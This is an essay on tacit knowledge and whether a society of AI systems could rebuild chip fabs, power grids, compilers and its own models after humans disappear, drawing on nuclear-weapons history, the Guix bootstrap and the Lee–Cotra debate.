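MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if the designers of nuclear weapons retired without training successors, the world would have uninvented these weapons in an important but qualified sense. Anyone who wanted one later would have to do something closer to reinventing it than to copying it.

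Part of their evidence is that the first designers badly underestimated the work. In an article for The Independent, they describe how physicists on the wartime Manhattan Project expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

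Nobody has yet lost the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, so the best guide to how long recovering it would take comes from countries that started with part of it. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from spies, but still took four years to reach its first test after starting a crash programme in August 1945. Britain took more than five years from its decision in January 1947, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Both countries spent much of that time building reactors and making plutonium, so these figures overstate the delay caused by missing know-how. They also show that determined governments could fill the gaps in less than a decade.

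Rebuilding a lost capability would take more than know-how. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) describes a nuclear weapons complex as a network of materials, skills, meanings and institutions, and argues that lasting disarmament means dismantling the whole network. A society trying to revive a chip industry would likewise have to rebuild a whole network.

### The vanished chip workers

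Lee imagines a much larger version of these cases, in which every chip worker vanishes and restarting the fabs takes perhaps decades. In his debate with Cotra, he describes the missing knowledge as spread among thousands of people in Taiwan, each handling something very specific. He expects similar gaps throughout the economy.

A chip fab would be harder to revive than a laser because more steps have to go right. If a chip needs 500 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it, all 500 must succeed to produce one working chip.

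| Success rate at each step | Share of chips that work |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 95% |

A crew that got every step nearly right would still throw away almost everything it made. A wafer also takes roughly three months to go through a modern fab, so full trials run one after another would give results only about four times a year. Engineers can learn faster by testing single steps and by trying different settings on many wafers at once.

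Chip companies behave as if much of their know-how is unwritten. Intel has long used a policy called Copy Exactly, under which engineers match a new factory to the original in every detail that might affect the process, because they cannot be sure which details matter. In 2023 TSMC postponed the start of production at its first large Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025. It blamed a shortage of workers with the skills to install the equipment, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. With their help, the factory started production in late 2024.

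Cotra's first reply to Lee is that AI systems would already have the know-how, because automating a Taiwanese specialist's work is profitable and companies would have trained AI systems to do it by reinforcement learning. Lee allows for something like this when he says some AI might hold all the information the others need.

The laser supports this reply, since a robot working beside the Canadian team would have seen where the capacitor went. Fogbank shows the reply's limits, because a system trained to imitate the original workers would have reproduced their results, including the impurity, only until somebody changed the purification method. To learn that the impurity mattered, the system would have needed practice under varied conditions, which factories avoid because varying the conditions wastes product.

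The reply also depends on how far automation has gone by the time people disappear. In today's leading fabs, vehicles on overhead tracks carry the wafers and software adjusts many settings, but people still maintain the machines and investigate unfamiliar faults. Lee suspects that most routine tasks are already automated, and that a fab still needs someone on the night shift with rare knowledge of how to fix a particular machine. If so, the know-how that only people still have is the kind with the fewest examples for AI systems to train on.

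Cotra's other reply is that sufficiently capable systems could relearn a skill by reading the textbooks and experimenting efficiently. Physicists working from the literature failed to build the laser, although it seems an ideal case for this approach. Each attempt took few resources, and success was unmistakable because the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke.

One reason may be that a laser that doesn't work gives few clues about what is wrong. If 20 details each have two possible settings and all must be right, a builder faces about a million combinations, but needs only 20 tests if each detail can be tested separately. Laser laboratories had oscilloscopes, and a physicist who used one to measure the current might have seen that the pulse was too slow and suspected the wire. Trial and error therefore depends more on good diagnosis than on the number of attempts. Kirgis and colleagues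 found current AI agents weak at diagnosis because they dropped promising ideas after one quick test.

Trial and error also requires a clear sign of success. When Collins studied early gravitational-wave detectors, he could not tell which ones worked, because the scientists disagreed about whether a working detector should have detected anything yet. Chips are more like the laser, since an electrical test shows whether a finished chip works.

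Automated laboratories give some direct evidence. In 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The system took its first recipes from published research, and in six cases it succeeded only after changing a recipe that had failed. This is the kind of relearning Cotra has in mind. But other chemists re-examined the results and argued that the laboratory had made no new materials, largely because its software had misread the X-ray patterns used to identify them. The robots could mix and heat powders well enough, but the system's method for checking what they had made was unreliable.

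The cases suggest that good AI systems could eventually recover most lost techniques, and that Lee's "decades" does not always hold. AI systems could also work on many steps at once. But every case involved a functioning society with electricity, instruments and suppliers, and a society of machines might not have these after a general breakdown.

### Power stations that need power to start

Many machines cannot start without the output of other machines. A large coal-fired power station uses roughly 5–10% of its electricity to run its own pumps, fans and coal mills. It needs outside power to start them, so it cannot start by itself if the whole grid is down.

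Engineers restart a grid that has lost all power with a procedure called a black start. A battery or diesel generator starts a hydroelectric station or a small gas turbine, which then powers a line to a larger station. Operators reconnect customers in small blocks, because supply and demand must stay in balance or the protective switches will shut everything down again. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, operators restored the Spanish transmission grid within about 16 hours, using hydroelectric stations and power from France and Morocco.

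After a global outage, no grid could draw power from neighbouring grids, though a grid can restart without outside power (a "black start"). A long delay would be a more serious problem. The batteries that power switches and communications at substations typically last for hours, so after a few weeks robots would have to take a portable power supply to each site. Some industrial plants would also be damaged. For example, if an aluminium smelter loses power for more than a few hours, the molten contents of its cells begin to freeze, and restarting it can take months.

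Chip factories have a slower version of the same problem, because their robots and control systems contain chips. A stock of working chips would serve the same purpose as the diesel generator. Without that stock, AI systems would have to go back to simpler machines, as Metzger and colleagues propose for the Moon. In their plan, however, technologists on Earth supply the knowledge.

### How programmers escaped a circular dependency

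Restarting software is also a problem because most compilers are written in the language they translate, so building one requires a compiler that already works. If every working compiler disappeared, the text of their source code would survive, but no machine could run it.

Programmers first worried about this for security reasons. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler could secretly add a flaw to the programs it built, including new versions of itself, without leaving a trace in the source code. To rule this out, programmers needed to start from something small enough to check by hand.

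In 2023 the developers of GNU Guix, a system for building and installing free software, completed what they call a full-source bootstrap. It starts from a 357-byte program, whereas the project once needed about 250 megabytes of ready-made programs. The 357-byte program only turns pairs of typed characters into bytes. Written as such pairs, it is 714 characters long, and a patient person could check them all against the processor's manual.

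The rest is a ladder of slightly better tools:

1. The first program builds others that keep track of positions in the code, so that programmers no longer have to calculate them.
2. These build an assembler, which lets programmers write short names for the processor's instructions.
3. The assembler builds a compiler for a small part of the programming language C.
4. That compiler leads, through several larger ones, to an old version of GCC, a standard C compiler.
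5. Old versions of GCC build newer ones, which build everything else.

The Guix version still needed an existing operating system, a ready-made program to direct the work, and a working processor, which source code can't supply. An AI society that kept one computer with all three, along with the source code and the 357 bytes, could rebuild its compilers.

Toolmakers have used a similar method to achieve precision. A machinist can make a flat surface without having one to copy by comparing three metal plates in pairs and scraping away the high spots. Two plates might fit together because one is domed and the other hollow, but if each of the three fits both of the others in every position, all of them must be flat.

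Extending this to a whole industry is much harder. A programmer can copy each stage perfectly and rerun a failed one in minutes, and the finished tools do not wear out. Each stage of rebuilding an industry would need its own materials, heat and machinery, some of which might come from a later stage. Errors in size and purity would also carry over from one machine to the next. Nobody has found an industrial equivalent of the 357 bytes, and the hundred-ton lunar seed was only an estimate of what one might look like.

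### Restoring a model or training it again

A society of AI systems might also lose some of its models. It could restore one from a saved copy of the weights or train a replacement from archived data and code.

Loading the weights requires the weights file, a description of the network's layers, the table the model uses to split text into fragments, inference software, and enough compatible chips. About a dozen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could run an 800-gigabyte model with 400 billion weights. A storage system that reads one gigabyte per second would load it in under 15 minutes.

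Retraining a model takes far more computation than running it. A common rule of thumb is that training requires six calculations per weight for each fragment of text. A model with 400 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion fragments, would therefore need 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations. One chip performing 400 trillion calculations a second would take about 2,850 years. 16,000 such chips would take a little over two months, but 100 would take more than 28 years, several times as long as the chips are likely to last. A badly damaged society might therefore be able to use its old models for years but never train another of the same size.

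Retraining would also require the code that cleaned the data, the training settings, and the tasks, tests and human ratings from post-training. Even then, the new model would differ from the old one because training starts from random weights. The new model might lack a skill the old one had.

| What the society has lost | Loading saved weights | Retraining from the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Most of its AI chips | Works with a dozen or so | Takes too long |
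| Every copy of the weights | Impossible | Possible if something can start and supervise the run |
| The training data | Works | Impossible |
| Trust in the model, because it learned something false | Brings the error back | Can remove the error if the data are corrected |
| Chips that suit the old network | Needs adapted software and enough memory | Can produce a smaller or different network |
| Lessons learned since the last save | Does not recover them | Recovers them only if agents recorded them |

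Retraining also has a circular dependency. If people were gone and every model had been lost, nothing could repair the data centre or start the training run. Archived data would help only if at least one capable model survived, or if someone had built a machine to start the process automatically. Protecting several scattered copies of the weights, and a few computers that could run them, would therefore be more urgent than protecting the data and code. The data and code would matter more over the long term, as chips and networks changed.

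### What an archive would have to contain

A society of AI systems would need to store its models' weights, training data and code, and tests of rare skills. The archive should include some small models that could run on crude chips. It would also need the source code for the society's other software, a bootstrap seed like the one Guix uses, and a description of the processor. An archive on disk is useless without a computer to read it, so the instructions for the first steps should be on paper or metal, in a form that a simple robot with a camera could read.

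Industrial knowledge would take up more room. Manuals and drawings would come first, but the laser case suggests adding photographs, measurements and video of skilled work, including details that seem unimportant. Records of failed attempts would save a newcomer from repeating them. Notes on why engineers made each choice would supply at least some of the understanding that Naur thought documents could not carry. Collins has proposed a small addition to scientific papers to help others repeat experiments. Similarly, each procedure could state how long its writers took to master it, so that a newcomer would know whether ten failures were normal.

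Some of the archive would have to be physical. Engineers could test samples of old materials for an impurity that no document mentioned. Reference instruments would show whether newer ones had drifted. Spare chips, portable generators and a written sequence for restarting the grid would break the circular dependencies, provided that something replaced the batteries and fuel as they aged.

Keeping a skill in use might take fewer resources than archiving it. NNSA paid to keep its assembly technicians in practice while they waited for Fogbank, and making a small batch in a pilot plant every year might have preserved the skill of producing it too. AI systems could keep a small, old-fashioned chip line running to preserve chipmaking skills.

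The surest way to find gaps in the archive would be to test it while experts are still alive. Engineers could shut down an old chip production line and ask AI systems that had never worked on it to restart it using only the archive. The line's former operators would watch without helping and write down each point where they wanted to interrupt.
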